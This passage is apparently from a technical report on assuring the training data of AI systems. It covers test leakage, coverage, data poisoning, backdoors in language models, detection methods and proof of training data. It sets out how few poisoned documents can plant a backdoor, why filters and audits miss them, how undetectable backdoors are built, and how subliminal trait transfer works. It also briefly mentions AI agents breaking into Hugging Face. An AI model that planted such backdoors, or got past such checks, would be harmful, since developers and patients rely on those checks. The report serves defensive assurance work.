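Jöckel and colleagues require test data to be unseen during development as well as correct and representative. When test items, or close copies of them, get into the training data, developers call it leakage or contamination. If a share *s* of the test has leaked and the model answers all of those items correctly, a model with a true accuracy of *a* will score

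*s* + (1 − *s*)*a*.

With *s* = 0.35 and *a* = 0.80, the score is 87%. Larson and Leach found almost exactly this much overlap in RVL-CDIP, where 35.2% of test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. (They counted two copies of the same form with different details filled in, since the task is to recognise the type of document.)

Comparing hashes finds only identical files, so it would miss two scans of the same sheet of paper. Larson and Leach used a model to pick the ten most similar training pages for each test page, then compared the details of the images and the text. When they tested this method on pairs they had judged by hand, every match it found was genuine, but it missed about one in six of the true matches. The true overlap is therefore probably higher than they measured.

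For language models, leakage is hard to avoid because the tests come from public websites. OpenAI used its GPT-5 model to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about SWE-bench Verified. Each could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions, sometimes word for word. One model reproduced the exact repair from a short hint. OpenAI published examples but no count for each model, so it is unclear how much leakage raised the scores. In one of the faulty problems, though, GPT-5.2 remembered an unstated detail from the software's release notes and used it to meet a requirement that a solver without that knowledge could only have guessed.

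Ashmore and colleagues also use "data leakage" for training data that include information the system will not have in use. For example, a hospital might give patients a special kind of identifier once they are diagnosed. A model that uses the identifier will score well in tests but fail on new patients. Engineers can look for features that predict the answer suspiciously well, but Ashmore and colleagues list detecting leakage reliably as an unsolved problem.

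To prevent leakage, Hawkins and colleagues want the verification data hidden from the developers and a log kept of the measures taken. The company can fairly easily keep 10,000 scans on a separate system, but keeping a published benchmark out of text that other people collect from the web is much harder.

### Specifying and counting coverage

Nobody can judge whether data are representative without first saying what the data should represent. Hawkins and colleagues start by describing the operating environment and listing its "dimensions of variation", such as the weather and the time of day for a car. For the classifier, these might be the patient's age and sex, the scanner model, the patient's position and the department that ordered the scan. A requirement can then be specific, for example that every scan should be typical of the machine types in use at the three hospitals.

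Ashmore and colleagues distinguish four sets of inputs that the data may need to cover. The largest contains everything the software can accept. The other three fall within it and contain the inputs expected in normal use, those that occur when another part of the system fails, and those an attacker might supply. A fly on a camera lens is part of normal use, but a cracked lens is a failure. The distinction affects how the company gets examples, because it can collect scans of patients wearing necklaces but may have to simulate a failing detector.

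Coverage is the share of the listed conditions for which the data contain at least one example. Hawkins and colleagues imagine a classifier for 43 road signs, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction. That makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. Checking the data against these combinations might reveal that there is no example of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning. If the engineers require only that each pair of values appears in the data, they need to cover just 1,107 pairs, but they may miss a problem that arises only when three conditions occur together.

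A continuous quantity such as age has to be divided into bands, and the choice of bands can hide a gap. An "under 18" band may look full even if it contains no infants. More importantly, coverage includes only the dimensions that somebody listed. If nobody lists "portable or fixed scanner", the data can cover 100% of the listed combinations, and a model trained on the data can still learn to recognise the portable machine.

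Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems will have gaps, and ask developers to explain why each is tolerable. Developers often fill gaps with simulated or altered data. If a classifier must handle X-rays tilted by up to 15 degrees in either direction, developers can rotate each X-ray in steps of one degree. This gives 31 versions of each X-ray, but they all show the same patient and add nothing to the coverage of age or disease.

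### Comparing two distributions

Coverage records whether a condition appears at all. To check the proportions, engineers compare two distributions, for instance the ages in the training set and the ages of the hospital's patients. A simple measure is the total variation distance,

D = ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|,

where *pᵢ* is the share of patients in group *i* and *qᵢ* is the share of the data. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Suppose 3% of the hospital's patients are children, 57% are adults under 65 and 40% are older, while the training set has 0%, 59% and 41%. D is then ½(0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01) = 0.03. This looks like a close match, yet the set has no children in it.

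Another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, adds up *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*) over all groups. It becomes infinite when the data lack a group that the hospital has, so it would reveal that children are missing, but a single patient in an unusual category can also make it infinite. Penquitt and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance, a variant that is always finite, to measure how much a suggested answer changed people's labels. No single number is enough for a safety claim, so the company should also report the comparison for each group.

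Tests of statistical significance do not help much in deciding whether data are representative. In a set of 200,000 scans, a difference between 40% and 41% in the proportion of older patients is far too large to be due to chance, but it may have no medical importance. A set of only 50 scans could easily include no children by chance.

Images are harder to compare because nobody can usefully list how often each pattern of pixels occurs. One approach is to train a second model to tell the two collections apart. If it does better than guessing on new images, the collections differ; otherwise, it has found no difference. The difference may be only a code printed in the corner, but such details can matter. Identification codes appear on 92% of the pages in RVL-CDIP, and Larson and Leach showed that a classifier given only features of the codes could sort the pages with 69% accuracy.

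The comparison also goes out of date, for example when a hospital starts to see older patients, so the company has to repeat it with recent scans. The company would need newly labelled scans to detect a change in the rule for "urgent".

### Rare cases and the fourth hospital

If a condition occurs in a share *p* of cases, a random sample of *n* independent cases will miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The formula is the same as in the label audit. The probability of a miss falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. Suppose one scan in 10,000 shows a particular kind of ruptured vessel. The 10,000 verification scans have a 37% chance of containing no example, and the company would need about 30,000 to be 95% sure of at least one. A single example would hardly test the model. To be 95% sure of at least ten, the company would need about 157,000 scans.

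These figures assume independent cases, but scans from the same hospital are not independent because they share scanners, staff, local habits and a local population. Suppose one hospital in five uses a scanner that causes the model to make errors. The chance that none of the company's three hospitals has one is 0.8³, or 51%, however many scans each hospital sends. Here *n* is the number of hospitals, and the company would need 14 of them to be 95% sure of including one with such a scanner.

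The same problem affects estimates of performance. Suppose the classifier's sensitivity is 94%, 91% and 88% at the three hospitals, with enough scans at each to measure it almost exactly. Treating the hospitals as a random draw from a larger population, with normally distributed results, a standard 95% prediction interval for a fourth is

91 ± 4.30 × 3 × √(1 + 1/3),

or 91 ± 15 points. Here 3 is the standard deviation of the three results, and 4.30 is the multiplier for a sample of three. Sensitivity at the fourth hospital could plausibly be as low as 76%. More scans from the first three would leave the interval unchanged, because the uncertainty comes from the differences between hospitals.

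Larson and Leach measured this kind of loss for documents. RVL-CDIP has 320,000 training pages, all from one archive about one industry. On pages from other sources, models that used only images lost up to 28 percentage points, while models that used text lost 3 to 4. The loss depends heavily on what the model relies on, so it would be a mistake to apply the 28-point figure to hospitals. The practical remedy is to test the classifier at the fourth hospital before using it there, or to restrict the safety claim to the first three.

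### Matching real proportions or adding dangerous cases

Engineers disagree about what "representative" should mean. Jöckel and colleagues base their requirements for test data on the statistics of random samples, which implies that cases should appear in the test data in proportion to how often they occur. Hawkins and colleagues want verification data that test a model "to breaking point", including realistic but difficult combinations that a random sample would seldom contain. The AI Act's phrase "sufficiently representative" does not specify which meaning applies.

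The argument for matching is that if the verification scans are a random sample of future patients' scans, the error rate on them estimates the error rate in use. However, rare dangers have little effect on this rate. Suppose 1% of scans show a collapsed lung, and the model misses 10% of these and makes errors on 1% of the other scans. Its overall error rate is 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.09%. If it missed every collapsed lung, its error rate would still be only 1.99%.

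Oversampling means including a larger share of rare cases than occurs in practice. If half of the 10,000 verification scans show collapsed lungs, the company can measure the miss rate to within about one percentage point. A sample that matched the real proportion would contain only 100 such scans, and 10 misses among them would be compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 5% to 18%. However, the raw error rate on the oversampled set is 5.5%, which is not the rate to expect in a hospital. To recover the expected rate of 1.09%, the company has to multiply the error rate in each group by that group's real share of patients and add the results.

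In training, oversampling rare cases distorts the model's probabilities. Suppose 1% of a hospital's scans are urgent, and the appearance of one scan fits urgent and routine equally well. The chance that it is urgent is 1%, but a model trained on equal numbers of urgent and routine scans will put it at 50%. Developers can correct the probabilities afterwards, or accept the extra false alarms because a missed emergency is worse. Ashmore and colleagues also recommend adding examples that will almost never occur in use, such as images designed to fool the model, because training on them can reduce errors on the inputs that do occur.

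The company should run both kinds of test and keep the results separate, because they support different claims. A random sample from the three hospitals supports a claim about how often the classifier errs there, while a set of difficult cases supports one about how it handles a collapsed lung or an infant, but only for the dangers that somebody thought to include. Combining the results into one error rate requires knowing the true share of each group, and if the company works out those shares from its own labels, any bias in the labelling carries over into the safety claim.

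## Deliberate manipulation of training data and the limits of detection

Even if an audit of 3,000 labels finds no errors, about 200 of the company's 200,000 labels could still be wrong, and an attacker who chose which records to alter might need to change far fewer.

### Who can manipulate the data

Outside contributors can add records but usually can't change or remove anybody else's. They pose little risk to the chest-scan company, which takes no scans from the public. Developers of language models, however, collect text from websites where anyone can post. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how much planted text would reach the training data. The researchers found comments on 3.4% of the web pages they examined. When they inserted their own comments into stored copies of such pages, the software that extracts text kept 71.9% of them, and 5.5%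 of the resulting pages passed the filters that developers use to choose training text. Multiplying these figures gives an overall success rate of 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the training data would have to target about 190,000 pages. The researchers think automated posting could reach that many. They posted nothing on live sites, though, so the estimate doesn't account for moderators deleting spam.

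A supplier can change the content and labels of anything it delivers before the company computes its own hashes. The company's supplier could mislabel or withhold any of its 50,000 scans but could not alter the hospitals' 150,000. A dishonest worker at an honest supplier could also tamper with the supplier's data. A firm that provides pretrained weights, or that the company hires to do the training, has even more power because it can change the model without changing any of the company's data.

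Insiders can change data after it has been checked. An engineer who can edit the labels and also holds the signing key can relabel a scan and sign a new baseline that matches. Insiders may also know which records the auditors plan to sample, or have access to the verification data used to detect a bad model.

An AI system that cleans, labels or generates training data has an insider's permissions and can make thousands of changes in minutes. It might make harmful changes by mistake, because somebody hid instructions in a document it was processing, or because its own training gave it a goal that its developers did not intend. A second copy of the same model is a poor choice for approving these changes, since both copies may have the same fault. AI agents without permission have also reached internal data sets, by breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026.

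### How many documents does an attacker need?

Earlier experiments on the initial training of language models assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came from Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

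The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also gave some of the smaller models half or twice as much text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the text, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

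The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and it failed with 100. The last column of the table shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if success had required the same share of poisoned text as in the smallest model's training data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
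| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

A possible explanation is that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the extra clean text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they kept the number of poisoned examples constant and raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success rate hardly changed.

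Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The study did not test whether the backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that commercial models undergo. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, directly tested whether a more dangerous behaviour survives later training on clean data. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The trigger was a kind of text that could occur naturally in a user's request, and it was meant to make the agent run an attacker's program. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters,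 ran the program in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. The agents almost never misbehaved without the trigger, and the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

This attack used far more than 250 documents, since a share of 0.1% was about 500,000. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 and used a rarer trigger, the success rate fell from 20% to 1.4% in a single run. A company should therefore not treat 250 as a universal threshold. Hu and colleagues also gave every model the same amount of text, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share.

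The experiments also disagree on whether larger models are more vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* used planted comments to make models favour one company over a rival. After fine-tuning on clean data, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, but they used larger models and measured a different behaviour, either of which could explain the disagreement.

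### Medical misinformation

An attacker can also do harm without a trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), published in *Nature Medicine*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models trained on the data more likely to repeat medical errors. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the corrupted models still performed as well as clean ones on standard tests. A tester could expose the errors without knowing a trigger, but would have to think to ask about the right subject.

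The researchers proposed checking the models' answers against a database of established medical relationships. This check caught 91.9% of harmful content and missed about one harmful item in twelve. They also reported an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Together, the two figures imply that about 80% of the alarms were correct. A hospital could use such a check as one layer of protection, but it works on answers the model has already written and does not change the model itself.

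### Why a fixed count matters

Quality limits for data are usually set as percentages. If the chest-scan company accepts up to 0.1% wrong labels, it tolerates 200 in a set of 200,000 and 2,000 in a set of two million. If an attack needs a fixed number of records, whatever the size of the set, the larger set is less safe under the same limit, and it also gives an attacker more places to insert those records.

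Random audits also get weaker as the dataset grows. Suppose an attacker alters 20 of the 200,000 scans. A random sample of 3,000 has a 98.5% chance of missing any given altered scan, so its chance of missing all 20 is about 0.985²⁰, or 74%. If there were two million scans, the same size sample would have a 97% chance of missing all 20. For the 13-billion-parameter model, assuming 1,000 tokens per document, a sample of 3,000 documents would have about a 0.3% chance of containing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

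Auditors may also fail to recognise an altered scan that they do draw. The change to the image may be too faint to see, or the false label may be one that a reasonable radiologist could have chosen. If auditors recognise an altered scan one time in five, the chance that the audit of 3,000 scans misses all 20 altered ones rises from 74% to 94%. Checking all 200,000 scans would almost certainly reveal the attack, but on average it would find only four of the altered scans and leave 16 in the data. If the company confirms even one alteration, it should therefore investigate everything from the same source, or everything handled by the same people.

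Comparing hashes would expose any scan that the attacker altered after the company set its baseline, so the audit matters for earlier changes.

General tests of the model offer little help. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share ε grew. The loss roughly followed

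Δ ≈ *C*ε*ᵃ*,

where *C* and *a* varied with the size of the model and the length of training. If the number of poisoned documents stays constant while the data set doubles, ε halves and the expected loss shrinks by a factor of 2*ᵃ*. Halder and colleagues did not test backdoors, and they used larger shares than a typical attack. But if their formula also holds for small shares, a backdoor that needs a fixed number of documents will leave less and less trace in a model's general performance as data sets grow.

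### Screening the records

Developers can look for poison in the data, in the finished model or in the model's reactions to possible triggers. Screening the data lets them remove the poison before it does any harm.

The simplest filters reject duplicates, strange strings of characters and low-quality text. More elaborate methods use a model trained on the suspect data. In spectral screening, for example, engineers record the values that the model computes internally for each example. Within each label, examples that share a trigger often differ from the rest in the same direction, so the engineers find the direction in which the values vary most and remove the examples that lie furthest along it. This works best when the poisoned examples share a feature that the clean ones lack.

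Filters are much less effective against ordinary-looking text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. The researchers also had a model rewrite the documents, as some developers do to improve quality, which removed odd-looking poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims. Hu and colleagues similarly found that their most effective documents were written in ordinary prose, with no unusual format for a filter to recognise.

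Even a very good filter flags too many documents for people to review. Suppose a collection has 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 2.6 million documents, of which about one in 10,500 would be poisoned. The developers could discard all the flagged documents without reading them. This would do little harm if those documents were typical of the collection, but more if the filter mostly flagged rare languages or technical subjects. A filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents would be too weak against an attacker who inserted 5,000, because about 500 would remain.

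### Inspecting the finished model

A company that downloads a model often can't see its training data, so it has to examine the model instead. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop ways of doing this. ("Trojan" is another name for a backdoor.) The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods.

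In weight analysis, engineers look for statistical oddities in the model's parameters. They may train many small models, some clean and some with backdoors, and train a detector to tell the two groups apart. The detector is fast because it doesn't require running the suspect model. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on smaller models for which such reference sets existed. It was much less effective on large, complex models because the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant.

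Trigger inversion is a search for the trigger itself. For the chest-scan classifier, engineers could look for a small change δ that makes the model call any urgent scan "routine". They would start with some urgent scans x₁ to xₘ and adjust δ to minimise

Σ L(*h*(xᵢ + δ), "routine") + λ|δ|,

where L is the loss, |δ| is the size of the change and λ sets how strongly the search favours small changes. If a tiny mark in one corner turns nearly every urgent scan into a routine one, the engineers have good reason to suspect a backdoor.

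Finding such a weakness would not prove that someone planted it, because a model can develop one without an attacker. TrojAI's researchers called these weaknesses "natural Trojans". For example, a classifier that has learned to associate a portable scanner's printed code with urgent cases may change its answer when the code disappears, even though nobody tampered with it. The search is still useful because the company needs to fix the fault whatever its cause, but the company can't use the result to determine whether its supplier is dishonest.

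Trigger inversion arguably did better than any other approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models grew, but that doesn't make it reliable enough for a safety claim, and it needs a great deal of computing power. Reese and colleagues also report that methods developed for one kind of model often failed on another, so a detector's record on language models would be poor evidence for its use on scans. They describe large language models as an unsolved problem, for which traditional detection is "obsolete and computationally infeasible". A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers, and a trigger could also be a topic or a style of writing.

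Engineers may find a backdoor but be unable to remove it. Reese and colleagues found that mitigation reduced the threat, but defenders still could not be sure that the model was clean. If the company has a trustworthy earlier version of its data, retraining from that version is safer than repairing the model. TrojAI focused on finished models and did not cover the screening of training data, so its results provide little evidence about how well screening works.

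### Backdoors that nobody can find efficiently

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest outside firm hired to train a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient method will find, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. A method is efficient if the time it needs does not grow explosively with the size of the problem.

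Their first construction works for any classifier. The firm adds a check for a valid digital signature concealed in the input, and the classifier changes its answer only when the signature is present. Without the firm's private key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This guarantee applies to clients who can only test the classifier. Someone who could examine its internal workings might notice the check.

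The second construction hides the backdoor even from a client with the full model and all the training data. Many training methods start from random numbers. The firm follows the agreed method on the agreed data but picks numbers that look random and contain a secret pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the backdoor stays hidden in two fairly simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve and that faint patterns in random data are hard to find. They do not cover the deep networks that most companies use.

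In the second construction, every scan in the company's manifest would be correct, unaltered and representative, and the model would still have a backdoor. Evidence about the data can't rule out this attack because the attack doesn't touch the data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers and require proof that the firm used them properly. A little more training afterwards is less promising, since they show that the signature-based backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the client knows how large a change the trigger involves, but a firm that knows about the noise can design a trigger to withstand it.

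An attacker who can only poison data has a harder task. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related result for attackers who influence the model only through the labels of its training examples. If a training program can learn the trigger rule from the attacker's labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same program and learn the rule too. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule succeeded or failed together.

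Kaneko's proof concerns reconstructing a backdoor's trigger rule, not detecting that one exists. The defender first needs hundreds of examples that set off the backdoor, so a hospital that has seen three unexplained failures has too few. The result is most useful after an incident, once investigators have collected enough cases to work out which other inputs would trigger the backdoor.

### Harmless-looking data from a related model

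Reading the records can also miss manipulation when no individual record contains anything wrong. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) took a "teacher" language model that preferred owls and had it write sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a "student" model on the sequences, it came to prefer owls too. A teacher could pass on misaligned behaviour in the same way. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

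The effect seemed to depend on the teacher and the student starting from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes research that suggests a mechanism. An instruction such as "you love owls" shifts the numbers inside the teacher in one direction, and training on the teacher's output pushes a related student in a similar direction. A student with a different internal structure might not respond the same way. But *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a newer finding that ordinary language, unlike number sequences, can carry a trait between models with different designs. Using an unrelated model to generate data is therefore a sensible precaution, but it may not be enough.

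Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The effect was reliable with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether those results fit the explanation. Even if the explanation is right, the effect would still matter in practice because many companies use LoRA. Cloud and colleagues also acknowledge, according to Nature Asia, that the traits they tested, such as favourite animals and trees, were simple.

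*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) studies what happens when only a few of the examples carry the trait. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on 500 poisoned examples and 100,000 clean ones, and measured how often a trigger made it answer in German. The result depended on the batch size, which is the number of examples used for each parameter update. With batches of 16, 32 or 64, the trigger never worked in nine runs. With batches of 256, the rate peaked at 24%, 2% and 24% in three runs. All the runs used the same number of poisoned examples, so that number alone does not determine whether an attack works. A single run in which the trigger has no effect is also weak evidence that a data set is harmless, because another run on the same data may turn out differently.

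Detection is still sometimes possible. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes one method that recovers a teacher's trait by searching for the instruction that best explains the data as a whole. Its own method identifies the trait from the changes that LoRA made to the student. Neither method involves reading the records one by one. In an assurance case, provenance therefore has to include the model that wrote or labelled each record and the model from which that one was developed. If the chest-scan company trained a model on 40,000 machine-written reports, a radiologist could confirm that every report was accurate and still not know what else the model had learned from them.

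### Certified defences

With a certified defence, developers don't have to find the poisoned records. They limit how much influence a small number of records can have, and prove the limit mathematically. The best-known method of this kind, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published in 2021 as Deep Partition Aggregation, is partition-and-vote training. For the chest-scan company it would work as follows:

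1. A program uses each scan's hash to assign it to one of 250 groups, which will have about 800 scans each.
2. The company trains a separate sub-model on each group, with fixed settings and a fixed random seed.
3. For each new scan, all 250 sub-models vote, and the label with the most votes wins.

Suppose 180 sub-models vote "urgent" and 70 vote "routine". Adding or removing one training scan affects only one group, so at worst it moves one vote from "urgent" to "routine" and reduces the lead of 110 by two. After 54 such changes the vote would be 126 to 124 and "urgent" would still win. A 55th could produce a tie. In general, if the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, the number of changes that the result is certain to withstand is

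(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − 1)/2, rounded down.

Editing a scan counts as removing one and adding another, because the edited scan's hash may put it in a different group. The result therefore withstands 27 edited scans, more than the 20 that the audit would probably miss. This holds no matter how ordinary the edited scans look or how clever the attacker is.

The guarantee applies to one prediction at a time. If the sub-models vote 130 to 120 on a difficult scan, the prediction withstands only four changes, so patients whose scans are hard to read get the least protection. The guarantee also shows only that a few records could not have changed the answer, which may still be wrong. A backdoor in pretrained weights can affect every vote if all 250 sub-models start from those weights. A fault in the labelling instructions can also affect every vote.

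The method's greatest drawback is lower accuracy, because each sub-model learns from a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 50,000 of which are for training. With 50 sub-models, accuracy was about 70%, compared with over 90% for ordinary models. For half of the test photographs, the guarantee covered no more than nine added or removed training examples. With 250 sub-models, accuracy fell to about 56%. The loss is greatest for rare conditions, because most sub-models are trained without any examples of them. If 20 of the company's scans show a particular ruptured vessel, at least 230 of its 250 sub-models will have been trained on none of those scans.

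Training 250 sub-models on small groups need not take much more computing than training one model on everything, but the company has to run all 250 for every new scan. That may be affordable for a small classifier, but it would be extremely expensive for a large language model, whose sub-models would each have only a fraction of the text they need. To withstand 250 added documents, the developers would need at least 501 sub-models, even if all of them gave the same answer.

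The company could apply the same idea more crudely by training one sub-model for each hospital and one for the supplier. If all four agree that a scan is urgent, "urgent" would still win by at least three votes to one even if the supplier had falsified all 50,000 of its scans. But each sub-model would learn the habits and equipment of a single source, and would probably do worse on scans from anywhere else.

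## Showing which data a model was trained on

The chest-scan company could hash, audit and sign its 200,000 scans and then train the classifier on something else. Storing the manifest's hash with the finished model does not prevent this, because anyone can copy a hash into a file. If a safety claim relies on the quality of a data set, the company also needs evidence that training on that data set produced the model's parameters.

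### These scans and no others

The company has to show that it trained the model on the scans in the manifest and on no other data. Showing that it used no other data is much harder. Training on a record often leaves a trace in the model, such as an unusually low loss on that record, and a tester who has the record can look for the trace. But a tester looking for undeclared data doesn't know which records to try.

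The company has to account for every update to the parameters, because a single unexplained update could have come from any data. It also has to confirm all of the data, because a check that confirmed 99.9% of a language model's training text could still miss all 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

Data can also influence a model without appearing among the training records. Pretrained weights carry the effects of the data their supplier used, and a training program's code can contain data. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that even the random numbers at the start of training can hide a backdoor. A complete account has to cover these as well as the scans.

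### Looking for traces in a model

A membership test estimates whether a developer trained a model on a particular record. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure how strongly a model with parameters *W* has memorised a record *d* as

M(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on unseen records) − (loss on *d*).

If the classifier's loss averages 0.40 on unseen scans and is 0.05 on one patient's scan, M is 0.35, and the hospital has some reason to think that the company used the scan. But the scan may be easy to classify, or the company may have used another scan of the same patient. A low M is even less informative. The hospital can't conclude from it that the company left the scan out, because Choi and colleagues found that memorisation peaks just after a model trains on a record and then gradually fades.

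Data owners can make their records easier to detect by adding faint marks that affect any model trained on them. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a way to check outsourced training, treats such marks as useful evidence of data use but not as proof that a developer followed the declared training process. The marks can't show what other data the developer used.

### Replaying part of the training

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced proof of learning in 2021. The developer saves the model's parameters every *k* steps and logs the settings and the data used in between. A verifier can then check any stretch of the log:

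1. Load the saved parameters *W*ₜ.
2. Train for *k* steps with the logged data and settings, which gives *W*′ₜ₊ₖ.
3. Accept the stretch if the distance between *W*′ₜ₊ₖ and the developer's saved *W*ₜ₊ₖ is below a threshold δ.

The threshold is necessary because graphics processors can introduce small rounding differences, so an honest replay rarely gives exactly the same parameters. If δ is too small, the verifier rejects honest developers, and if it is too large, a dishonest developer can hide changes within the tolerance. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to invent the method, showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that forged logs could pass the check using a fraction of the computation needed for honest training. They concluded that nobody can make the method provably robust without a better theory of how deep learning works.

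Proof of learning was also designed for a different purpose, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes as letting developers show that they used the computing power needed to train a model. A forgery that takes more computing than honest training doesn't threaten that claim, but it does threaten a claim about data. Choi and colleagues therefore defined a stricter goal, proof of training data, under which a developer should be unable to pass off a false data set with any feasible amount of computing. The verifier must be able to detect checkpoints that could not have come from the declared data. The developer must also be unable to find a second data set that would produce the same model through honest training, so they require the developer to fix the order of the data and the random starting parameters in advance.

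Replaying all of the training would be the simplest check, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Choi and colleagues replay only a few suspicious stretches and apply a memorisation test, which needs less computation, to the rest. If the company trained on a group of scans between two checkpoints, the model's memorisation of those scans should jump at the later checkpoint.

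The size of the jumps gives an estimate of the share of scans the company skipped. The estimate uses a cutoff set so that 10% of unseen scans have jumps below it. Suppose only 1% of the scans the company used fall below that cutoff. If the company secretly skipped 30% of the group, 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7% of the group would fall below it. Dividing this by 10% gives 37%, an upper estimate of the share skipped.

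These checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training. The memorisation effect appeared in language models with up to a billion parameters. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a check that uses so little computation will almost certainly miss a false data set that differs from the real one in only a few records. The memorisation test is also poor at detecting added records, because a model can memorise some undeclared records as well as all the declared ones.

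### How much to replay

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measured how often partial replay catches cheating. In their scheme, a scientist publishes a training plan, trains a model and, after each pass through the data, publishes a hash to commit to the checkpoint. A second scientist trains a reference model under the same plan, compares the statistics of the two runs and replays ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps each. The researchers tested the scheme on 2,700 runs of small models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Some runs were honest, and in others a simulated cheat reversed part of each parameter update, corrupted the training data or fabricated part of the run.

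If a share *s* of the run is fabricated and the verifier replays *k* segments, the chance that the cheat escapes is at most about

(1 − *s*)ᵏ.

If a verifier replays ten random segments of a run that is 10% fabricated, the chance of missing all the fabricated segments is 35%. In the experiments, the full check accepted between 31% and 47% of such runs, depending on the type of model. It accepted 2–4% of runs that were 30% fabricated and none that were half fabricated. To have a 95% chance of catching a run that is 10% fabricated, a verifier needs to replay 29 segments. Comparing statistics could not distinguish fabricated runs from honest ones, because the simulated cheat had copied genuine statistics and added a little noise.

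Overall, the check had an F1 score between 0.906 and 0.976 and wrongly rejected 0–4.4% of honest runs. It caught every run with corrupted data, but the cheat had corrupted at least 10% of the records. A few false labels would be much harder to catch. For one type of model, the tolerance was as high as 0.84, so a replay could differ from the committed result by 84% of the distance the parameters had moved and still pass. Each segment covered 6,400 records, so one false label would probably change the result too little for the check to detect.

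Nguyen and colleagues also point out that a cheat who alters only one segment has at most a 12% chance of being caught. They did not test cheats who adapt to the check, or build the public ledger meant to hold the hashes. Their method also does not check that the segments join up and lead to the submitted model, so a developer could commit one run and submit a model from another. Comparing the hashes at the ends of neighbouring segments would fix this.

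Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing time as training the model again, mainly because of the reference run. Replaying the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds.

### Recording every update

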